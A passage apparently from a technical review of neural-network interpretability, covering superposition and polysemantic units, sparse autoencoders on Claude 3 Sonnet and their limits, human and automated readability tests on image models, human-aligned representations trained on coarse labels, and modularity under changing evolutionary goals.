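A network must also compute new features from the stored ones, which takes far more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that compute many ANDs, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both active. With the right weights, the network must be able to output any list of d′ ANDs in any order. A list of d′ items has d′! possible orders, so the weights must contain about d′ log₂ d′ bits to specify one. A few layers of m × m weights, with a fixed number of bits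 per weight, contain only some multiple of m² bits, so the number of outputs can be at most on the order of m²/log m.

For a million outputs, the order alone takes about 18.5 million bits to specify, so a single layer with 8-bit weights would need at least 1,520 units to store that many bits. If only a few features are active at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the limit on outputs. An added objective that requires new computations therefore needs more capacity than one that only requires the network to store something. However, the limit on outputs applies to a design that must handle every such list, and a network for one particular list may need much less.

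Trained networks sometimes compute with shared units. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas built from ANDs and ORs. The networks gave each AND a distinct set of hidden units and connected both of its inputs to every unit in the set. Each unit computed roughly ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are on. The sets overlapped, so each unit also served several other ANDs. Most units would have looked meaningless alone, but for some of the networks the researchers worked out the full computation by checking which weights were positive, negative or near zero. When they made the formulas longer without enlarging the network, it could no longer fit a distinct set for each AND, and its accuracy broke down.

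A network with more features than units sometimes drops features instead of sharing units among them. Shi and colleagues review studies in which 50 hidden units had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs. The first study reported a lower loss than a network could reach by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. Later work traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task. Without the mixing, networks trained on squared error handled half the inputs and dropped the others. When the loss gave more weight to large errors, the networks spread each input over five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. The form of the loss, as well as the number of features, therefore affects whether a network's units become polysemantic.

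### Units that mix features with room to spare

Polysemantic units can also appear in a network that has more than enough dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with at least as many hidden units as features. In these networks, the random starting weights can link two features most strongly to the same unit. A penalty that pushes each feature to concentrate on few units can then keep both features on that unit, and so can noise in the hidden activity, as *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit, even though at least 900 units would have no feature.

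Rotated layouts like that of berry network A also produce polysemantic units. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers have not measured how much each of these causes contributes in real models. A count of polysemantic units therefore doesn't show that a network has too many objectives, and training it on fewer might not make the units less polysemantic.

Some evidence suggests that the number of features per unit matters. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, researchers split units into a larger number of more sparsely connected ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, and the gains were largest where each unit had carried the most features.

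### Undoing the overlap in Claude 3 Sonnet

If overlap is only a form of compression, people may be able to reverse it with a sparse autoencoder, which gives each feature its own entry in a large dictionary. The most prominent demonstration is by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their autoencoders minimised

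(reconstruction error)² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ is how active the entry is, and λ sets how strongly the penalty favours using few entries. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes.

| Dictionary entries | Inactive over 10 million tokens | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token (a word or part of a word), and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down on code with a bug made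 the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. Like the edits to the CoinRun agent, this shows that the directions affect what the model does.

Another model, Claude 3 Opus, did most of the rating by scoring how well the descriptions of entries matched the text that activated them. It rated randomly chosen entries as considerably easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. The researchers inspected 50 of each and reached the same conclusion, since the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. To test how complete the dictionary was, a human rater also judged whether descriptions of the most active entries named particular concepts.

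Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. The dictionary had about 12 million working entries, and a concept had an even chance of getting one if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working entries. Broader training adds this kind of rare feature. Templeton and colleagues thought their list could be orders of magnitude too short, and that finding all the features with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had.

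They also found entries for deception, flattery and bias, and pointed out that training on diverse text should lead a model to develop such features. A model trained on narrower data might lack some of them, leaving an overseer fewer useful features to find. But they did not train a narrower model for comparison, so although people could partly decode the broadly trained one, the results don't show that breadth made this easier.

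### How well the method has held up

Research since then has weakened the case that dictionary entries are the network's own features. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a test in which a language model used an entry's description to predict when the entry would be active. The near-random autoencoders mentioned earlier scored 0.87, and trained ones scored 0.90. People also find patterns readily, even in random directions. In BERT, an earlier language model, annotators found a common pattern in the most activating sentences for 80% of the individual units they examined and for 82% of random directions. A sensible description is therefore weak evidence by itself that an entry is one of the network's own features, although some tests that edit a model's behaviour do distinguish trained dictionaries from near-random ones.

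The penalty for using many entries can distort the result. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active for every dog. An accurate dictionary uses two entries for a dog, so the penalty described above is 2. It could instead use one entry for "dog and animal" combined, which has length √2 and so reduces the penalty to about 1.41, and keep the "animal" entry for other animals. The reconstruction is just as good, but the entry that people label "animal" no longer activates for dogs. Researchers call this absorption. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, they found an entry for words beginning with S that did not activate for "short". Anyone monitoring that entry would have missed the word, even though the examples that activated it most strongly looked right.

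Changing the dictionary's size does not solve this. Larger dictionaries split features, as with the 11 entries for San Francisco, and the splits may not reflect anything in the model. In one artificial test with two true features, a dictionary of 1,000 random entries scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. Dictionaries that are too small merge features that tend to occur together. Two dictionaries trained on the same activity from different starting points can also differ, but Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which the entries that reappeared carried most of the useful information.

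The part that dictionaries leave out also affects the model's behaviour. In a related method that traces how features affect one another through a whole model, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through the unexplained remainder. Researchers who applied the method to a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

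When people already know what they are looking for, a simple probe usually works better than a dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that probes built on dictionary entries did worse on average than ordinary linear probes in each of four settings: scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and changed conditions. The main advantage of dictionaries is that they can reveal features nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues, for example, had not expected an entry for internal conflict to be relevant when they studied deception.

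Some overlap may also be worth keeping. Language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish this kind of overlap, which reflects a real relationship, from overlap that only saves space, such as that between marine biology and abstract algebra. A dictionary with a separate entry for each day would be easy to label, but it would lose the order of the week.

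## People guessing what single units in image models respond to

A language model did most of the rating of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, but Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people to test how well humans understand single units in image models. They sampled 767 units from nine models that differed in size, design and training. They mainly wanted to know whether larger models and datasets had made units easier to understand, but some of their comparisons are also relevant to the effect of adding objectives.

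All nine models can classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. In each trial, participants used nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference pictures to choose between two new ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants saw real photographs as references, while others saw synthetic images made by feature visualisation, the method that produced only clouds of colour in most of the CoinRun network.

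Each participant practised first, then completed 40 trials, each about a different unit, with five easy trials mixed in to check attention. About 30 people judged each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 responses and analysed the 76,000 that passed all their quality checks.

### Similar scores for very different training

The study comes closest to testing broader training with two pairs of models. One pair used ResNet-50, a common image network, and the other used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. In each pair, one model was trained on about a million labelled ImageNet pictures, and the other was a CLIP model, trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. Captions mention far more kinds of thing than ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the CLIP models had more to learn.

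Participants who saw real photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues found no gap as large as ten percentage points, the size they had decided would matter in practice. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, a network almost a decade old with less than a tenth of ConvNeXt's parameters.

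In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the ImageNet versions. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets might make later layers more readable and early layers less so, an effect the averages may hide.

These results seem to conflict with the CoinRun study, but the ratings there stopped rising once the agents succeeded on nearly all new levels. The image models had all learned to classify new photographs, so they may have been past the point where more variety helps.

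The comparisons also changed several things at once. A CLIP model differs from its ImageNet counterpart in both data and objective, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt differ in architecture, size and training method. The study shows that these combined changes did not make units more readable, but it can't isolate the effect of adding an objective.

### Robustness as an added objective

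One comparison came closer to adding a single objective. Small changes to a picture, often too faint for people to notice, can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by replacing the usual loss for a picture x with label y, ℓ(f(x), y), with

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

Zimmermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to classify pictures correctly even after the most damaging change to the image within a set size limit.

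With synthetic references, participants did substantially better on the robust network than on the ordinary one, and better than on every other model except GoogLeNet. With real photographs, robust training brought no such improvement. Even for the robust network, photographs helped participants much more than synthetic images did.

The difference may come from how the synthetic images are made. In an ordinary network, feature visualisation often produces fine patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to people. A robust network responds to fewer of these patterns, so feature visualisation is more likely to produce recognisable shapes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, a 2025 paper, found that this advantage extends to CLIP models. The added objective therefore made feature visualisation work better, but there is little sign that it changed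 how well people could understand a unit from real examples.

Robust training may also reduce superposition. In toy models, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small changes to the input can easily disrupt. The remaining features overlap less, but only because others are gone, as in the chess and volcano example. The paper leaves open whether this makes real models easier to interpret.

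Any benefit may also be limited to images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes image classifiers' features more interpretable to people, but robust features in other kinds of data do not match patterns people perceive the way they do in images.

### How much an 80% score means

In the standard trial, the two new pictures came from the extremes of a unit's activity. For units in ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing less extreme pictures while keeping the references the same. In the first harder version, the strongly activating picture came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of pictures did. Even so, scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. With photographs, scores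 fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to understand in the standard trial were therefore not necessarily easy to understand with less extreme pictures.

The milder pictures may excite a unit for a different reason than the strongest ones do, which would make the harder trials unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the units' activity and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This does not fully rule out the possibility, because a unit that responds to several features could also produce a single peak. In either case, participants learned little from the strongest examples about the unit's behaviour on other pictures, which is most of what it does in the network.

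Participants can also get the standard trial right without understanding the unit. If all the weakly activating references show corn, they can reject the new picture with corn in it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer.

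In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but the vision transformer is further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Small differences between models in the original study, including GoogLeNet's lead over newer designs, are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

### Why human-like decisions did not help

In the nine models, more human-like decisions did not go with more readable units. Before the study, there was a reasonable argument that broader training would make units easier to recognise. Image models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like those of people, including some of the same mistakes. If they do so because they rely on the same features as people, their units should be easier to recognise too.

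Zimmermann and colleagues did not establish why, but the berry networks suggest one reason. Units that mix several properties can support the same decisions as units that each carry one, so two networks that make the same decisions can differ greatly in how readable their units are.

Relying on the same parts of a picture as people do doesn't seem to be enough to make a model's features readable either. Across the six models that Colin and colleagues tested in 2026, how closely a model matched people in this way had no significant relationship with how well people understood its features. Models that more closely matched people's sense of which broad categories are similar did tend to have more readable features.

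### The same test on 835 models

Human trials are too expensive to run on every unit of a large model. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For each of the two new pictures, the program calculates

D = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

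If D₊ is the result for the correct picture and D₋ the result for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(D₊ − D₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets how quickly the probability rises with the difference. For example, if D₊ is 0.3, D₋ is −0.1 and α is 5, then p = σ(2), or about 0.88. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. Across units, the automated scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human scores. The researchers then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and ran trials with 236 new participants. Participants did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

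They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. More accurate models tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet classified 69% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and no model that classified more than 88% correctly scored above about 0.86. The most readable units scored about 0.95 in every model, so the averages differed mostly because some models had more very unreadable units than others.

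Units tended to be more readable in wider layers. This fits the idea that features overlap less when a layer has more units, although wider layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. If this is right, a network's units may be easier to read when simple features are enough to meet its objective.

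This larger study shares some of the first study's limits. Every model had at least some training on ImageNet, and the models differed in many ways besides their objectives. The automated score also has the same weakness as the original trial, because a program, like a person, can identify the right picture by rejecting the wrong one.

### Scoring directions instead of units

Both studies mainly tested single units, so they could miss features that a network spreads over several. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They used 481 participants and two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, the method from the CoinRun study, to find ten directions in the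 layer's activity on those pictures, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

To make it harder to succeed by elimination, the researchers also took the weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones where possible, though they thought this only partly solved the problem. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

| Network | Single units | Learned directions |
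|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the directions better than single units in both networks. ResNet-50's directions were significantly easier to understand than VGG16's, but the two networks' units did not differ significantly. ResNet-50 spread each direction over more units, which may be why its units did not show the same advantage. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached a similar conclusion about single units in AlexNet, another image classifier, after comparing them with the principal components of its activity.

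The nine models might therefore have differed in ways that a test of single units could not detect. In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues looked for such differences in six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train broadly to serve many purposes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions in each model's final representation and selected those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 pictures.

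They also replaced the choice between two pictures with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. After seeing examples of what activated a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture or described it in their own words. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The results come from 377 participants.

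| Model | Training | Location | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone, with an objective that favours local features | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result against the claim that broad training improves legibility, because the method allows for features spread over several units. But the models still differed in data and objective. The researchers also used only ImageNet pictures and chose features that help identify ImageNet categories, which may have favoured the models trained on labels.

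Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance on any of three benchmarks, and conclude that the two are unrelated. But with only six models, they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Models that were better at classification and at dividing a picture into objects tended to have less readable features, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.77.

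The best predictor of readability was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the picture. DINOv3's objective encourages this concentration, and its location score was almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. An added objective may therefore have helped, but the models also differ in other ways. In the 2023 study, a similar measure did not predict which single units people would understand.

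Participants' confidence was a poor guide, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on both measures in the table. Automated scores for learned directions are not yet a dependable substitute for testing people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess what a feature stood for from captions of small image patches, then predict the feature's activity on other patches. They checked the resulting score in a user study and compared it with common measures of sparse autoencoder quality. The common measures agreed neither with this score nor with one another, so a developer using one of them to choose the most readable model might have chosen differently with another.

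## Image models trained on eight labels or on a thousand

Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers and found that those with more readable features also tended to match people's judgments more closely about which broad categories of object are alike. This match is a form of human alignment, the third sense of legibility. Researchers can measure it without asking anyone to interpret a feature, and they can train a model to improve it.

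### Picking the odd one out

Much of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three pictures of different objects and pick the one least like the other two. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree when the objects are a knife, a table and a candelabra.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested a wide range of image models on the same task. For each pair of pictures, they took the model's activity patterns, a and b, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

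similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the third is the model's odd one out. Random choices would match people's 33% of the time. No model could do better than about 67%, because people often disagree with one another.

More accurate image classifiers were hardly any better at this task (the correlation was about 0.1). Networks with different designs but the same loss scored similarly, while copies of ResNet-50 trained with different losses scored quite differently. Models trained on captions, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, matched people substantially better than models trained on ImageNet alone. Data and objective therefore mattered much more than size or architecture.

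This favours broad training, but the broadly trained models differed from the others in their pictures, labels and losses. To test whether learning more distinctions makes a network more human-like, researchers need networks that differ only in their labels.

### Making eight labels from a million pictures

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of vision networks on ImageNet pictures, labeled with either the usual 1,000 categories or between 2 and 64 broad classes. For each network design, they kept the training procedure the same and changed only the size of the final layer to match the number of labels.

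Most of the broad classes came from an existing network, such as CLIP. Mehta and Bonner collected its activity for about 1.26 million pictures and found the principal components. They then split the pictures in half along each component. If zᵢⱼ is the position of picture i along component j, and mⱼ is the median position, then

bᵢⱼ = 1 if zᵢⱼ > mⱼ, and 0 otherwise

One component gives two classes, two give four and three give eight. With three, the label is 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃, so a picture above the median on the first and third components but not on the second gets label 5.

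In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches. The eight resulting classes are very mixed, and each contains between about 94,000 and 221,000 pictures. A label chosen from eight carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for one chosen from 1,000.

The new networks started from random weights. They learned from the pictures and these labels, and never received CLIP's activity.

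### Comparing tables of similarities

A network's units do not correspond one to one with places in a brain, so Mehta and Bonner compared patterns of similarity instead. For every pair of pictures, they calculated

dissimilarity = 1 − r

where r is the correlation between the two patterns of activity. They made the same kind of table from brain recordings and from people's odd-one-out choices, then measured how well the two tables ranked the pairs in the same order. Here is an invented example.

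| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat and truck | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The cat and dog are the most alike in both tables, but the other two pairs are in opposite order. The rank correlation is 0.5. It would be 1 if all three ranks matched, and would average 0 if the orders were unrelated.

The brain data came from scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. The similarity data summarised about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by around 12,000 people. Mehta and Bonner used one set of pictures to choose each network's best-matching layer and a different set to score that layer.

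### A closer match with fewer labels

Networks trained on as few as eight classes aligned with the higher visual areas of both species at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. Training made little difference in early visual areas, and an untrained network matched macaque V1 best.

Mehta and Bonner also ran a more flexible test, which used weighted sums of a network's activity to predict the human brain responses. Networks trained on eight broad classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. The brain data are therefore better evidence that a thousand labels are unnecessary than that they are harmful.

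The difference was larger for human similarity judgments. On 380 kinds of object, the network trained on eight CLIP classes scored 0.576 and the 1,000-class network scored 0.392. The eight-class network was closer to people's judgments for 82% of all 1,854 kinds, and its average was higher in every broad category, such as animals, food and tools.

Networks trained on broad classes also scored higher than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more pictures. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these gaps were statistically significant, and the existing models differed in many other ways. The advantage over 1,000-class training is better established because only the labels differed in that comparison. It also appeared in ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, although they trained only one network of each design for each set of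 labels.

The loss may explain part of the advantage. The usual classification loss depends only on the probability that a network gives to the correct label. For a given probability, confusing two breeds of terrier produces the same loss as confusing a terrier with a truck, so the loss does not directly reward a network for representing terriers as similar. Broad classes, by contrast, give many similar animals the same label.

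The eight-class network also doesn't seem to be a simplified copy of the 1,000-class one. Mehta and Bonner reduced networks of both kinds to their first few principal components, and the eight-class network matched people better when they kept at least three. If broad training only removed detail, the two should have matched people about equally well after this reduction.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* predicts that models trained on a broader set of tasks will match brains more closely, and these results count against that prediction. The results don't contradict Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which is about how many networks can do a task, not whether those networks resemble people.

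### What the labels already contain

Eight labels taken from CLIP are less simple than they seem, because CLIP's main components reflect its training on captioned pictures. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the 3-bit limit applies to the label, not the knowledge used to choose it. If a network trained on these labels aligns with humans, that alignment could come from CLIP's broad training.

They therefore tried labels from several other sources, including WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. They replaced each ImageNet category with a more general WordNet term, which gave between 2 and 57 classes. The table shows when the resulting networks matched people better than the 1,000-class network did.

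| Source of labels | Similarity judgments | Human higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, AlexNet or a supervised vision transformer | Better from 2 classes | At least equal with enough classes |
| DINOv3 | Better from 8 classes | At least equal with enough classes |
| WordNet | Better from 10 classes | Better at 57 classes |

The AlexNet result shows that the broad classes don't have to come from a model with CLIP's broader training. Networks trained on broad classes taken from AlexNet, which had learned only ImageNet's 1,000 categories, matched human judgments better than networks trained on the categories themselves. The broad classes still depended on AlexNet having learned all 1,000 categories.

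The WordNet labels did not depend on any network's representation. In a further test, Mehta and Bonner sorted the categories by whether the objects were natural or manufactured, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. They did this by hand after a language model had proposed initial answers. The results were similar to those with CLIP's classes. However, both the WordNet labels and the hand-sorted ones contained human knowledge about which differences between objects matter.

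Splits based on raw pixels divided the pictures by properties such as brightness and contrast, without using such knowledge. Networks trained on these splits matched higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. Training on few labels can therefore make a network human-like only if the labels group pictures similarly to how people do.

With WordNet labels, alignment rose as the number of classes increased from 2 to 57, but it was lower with all 1,000. A network trained on just two classes from CLIP beat the 1,000-class network on similarity judgments, while it took ten WordNet classes to do the same. This may be because CLIP's representation supplied some useful knowledge, or because WordNet's most general divisions are a poor way to sort photographs.

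Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the usual number, matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The same caution applies because Mehta and Bonner used all 1.26 million pictures to define the broad classes, so the labels on the 10,000 pictures reflected patterns in the full set.

*Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) had already reported promising results with broad labels. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh and colleagues trained two AlexNet models on 330,000 pictures from 86 categories. One had to name the category, and the other had to produce all of the object's semantic features, the properties that people associate with it. The second model matched people's similarity judgments better, so training a model to produce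 more information can also help.

That network had to predict more about each picture and Mehta and Bonner's networks had to predict less, but the results may have a common explanation. Different animals share many properties and a broad label, so training on either rewards a network for recognising what the animals have in common, while training on separate category names does not. If this is right, adding objectives makes a network more human-like when the objectives link things that people consider similar.

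### Human judgments as a training objective

Developers can also train directly on people's choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues did a limited version of this by leaving each model unchanged and fitting a matrix W that transformed its final activity. If S₁₂ is the similarity of pictures 1 and 2 after the transformation, the probability that a person would pair them is

p = exp(S₁₂) / (exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃))

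They chose W to maximize the probability of people's actual choices, with a penalty on large weights. This substantially improved agreement on new pictures and on two other sets of judgments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. So the models must already have contained much of the relevant information, but their original similarities weighted it differently than people do. The models represented food and animals well, but some human concepts, such as sports and royal objects, were still hard to recover.

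Fitting also makes the results harder to interpret. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgments to test whether a good fit identifies real alignment. They warn that the best-fitting model isn't always the right one.

Later work used human similarity judgments to change the models themselves. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, compared a model called AligNet with a control model that started from the same base. The comparison used the 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which the models disagreed most. People consistently rated pairs as more alike when AligNet represented them as more similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) says that reorganising a model's representations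 can also make it more robust and reliable.

None of this shows that people can read the resulting features more easily. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used 119 participants to test whether they can. They compared DINOv2 with a version other researchers had trained further on human judgments, and with the newer DINOv3. Participants did the same clicking task as in the six-model study, in which a location score of 50 is chance level.

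| Model | Agreement with human judgments | Location score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 trained on human judgments | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77% |

Training on human judgments raised DINOv2's location score by almost 16 points but lowered its classification accuracy by seven. This is direct evidence that an added objective can make features more readable, even though the objective concerned the similarity of pictures, not the features themselves. But the evidence comes from only one model, and agreement was measured on the same collection of judgments used for the extra training.

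The reason for the improvement is less clear. The extra training used human judgments about small differences between similar pictures. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre found no significant relationship across six models between readability and agreement with this kind of judgment. All six models agreed with between 83.5% and 87.8% of these judgments. Their agreement with human judgments on THINGS, where the objects come from different categories, ranged from 40.8% to 50.7% and had a correlation of 0.84 with readability.

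The extra training also made the features' responses more concentrated in small parts of a picture, and this concentration was the best predictor of readability in the six-model study. People may have understood the features better because they were easier to locate, not because the model's measure of similarity was closer to a human's. The features also looked less visually rich, so some of the gain in readability may have come from discarding detail.

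Mehta and Bonner's networks could help separate these explanations, because they score highly on THINGS without any training on human judgments. The researchers did not ask people to interpret the networks' features. They acknowledge that a few broad classes can't teach a network everything human vision does, such as telling similar species apart. They suggest training a network on broad classes first and adding finer ones later.

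### Using alignment to read a network

High alignment helps a person predict which inputs a network will treat alike. If the network's similarities match the person's own, they can better predict its response to wolves from its response to dogs. They can do this without understanding any individual unit.

Alignment is much less informative about individual units. Rotating a network's activity by 45 degrees, as in the example with colour and shape, leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. The original and rotated networks would therefore make identical odd-one-out choices, even if only the original had units that a person could easily name.

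A high score can also depend mostly on a few broad distinctions, just as a few strong signals can dominate the comparison in Lampinen and colleagues' small network. People's similarity judgments in THINGS fall into clear groups, such as animals and tools, so a network that separates those groups gets much of the ranking right.

People's judgments also reflect only the differences they notice. If a classifier relies on a faint texture that nobody sees, its similarities may differ from human ones, but you can't tell from the score that the texture is the cause. If the texture has little effect on the overall pattern of similarity, the score may hardly change. An overseer looking for unexpected features would still have to examine the network's activity directly.

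## Networks evolved under changing goals

In most of the experiments so far, a network's objectives stayed the same throughout training. Objectives can also replace one another, as they do for living things when their surroundings change. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) suggested that such changes might explain why organisms consist of fairly separate parts, such as hearts and livers, while networks evolved on computers usually became tangled.

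A network is modular if its units fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. If each group also handles one part of the problem, a person can study the groups one at a time and is more likely to learn what each does.

### Goals with shared parts

Kashtan and Alon used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of networks, copy the most successful ones with small random changes, and repeat this for many generations. In one experiment they evolved circuits of logic gates with four inputs, which had to compute

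(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

or, under the alternative goal, the same expression with OR in place of AND. In another experiment, small neural networks received the pixels of an artificial retina, four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns counted as an object in the left half, and certain others as an object in the right half. The networks had to report whether there was an object on both sides or, under the alternative goal, on at least one side.

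Evolution towards a single fixed goal produced tangled networks. When the goal kept switching, the retina networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. A modular network can adapt quickly to such a switch because only the final part has to change. Changing how a tangled network combines the answers is likely to disturb how it detects the objects. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later explained the effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They call goals like these, which change but share the same subproblems, modularly varying goals.

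The usual measure of modularity compares a network's connections with what chance would produce:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the group's units. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if the same ends were joined at random. A program searches for the division into groups that gives the highest Q.

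Suppose a network has 11 connections, with five inside each of two groups and one between them. Each group has 11 connection ends, so Q is 2 × (5/11 − 1/4), or about 0.41. With four connections inside each group and three between them, Q falls to about 0.23.

Q is based on counts of connections, not on what those connections do. Two strong connections between groups can cancel each other out, and a well-separated group may still have no function that a person could describe.

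### Attempts to repeat the result

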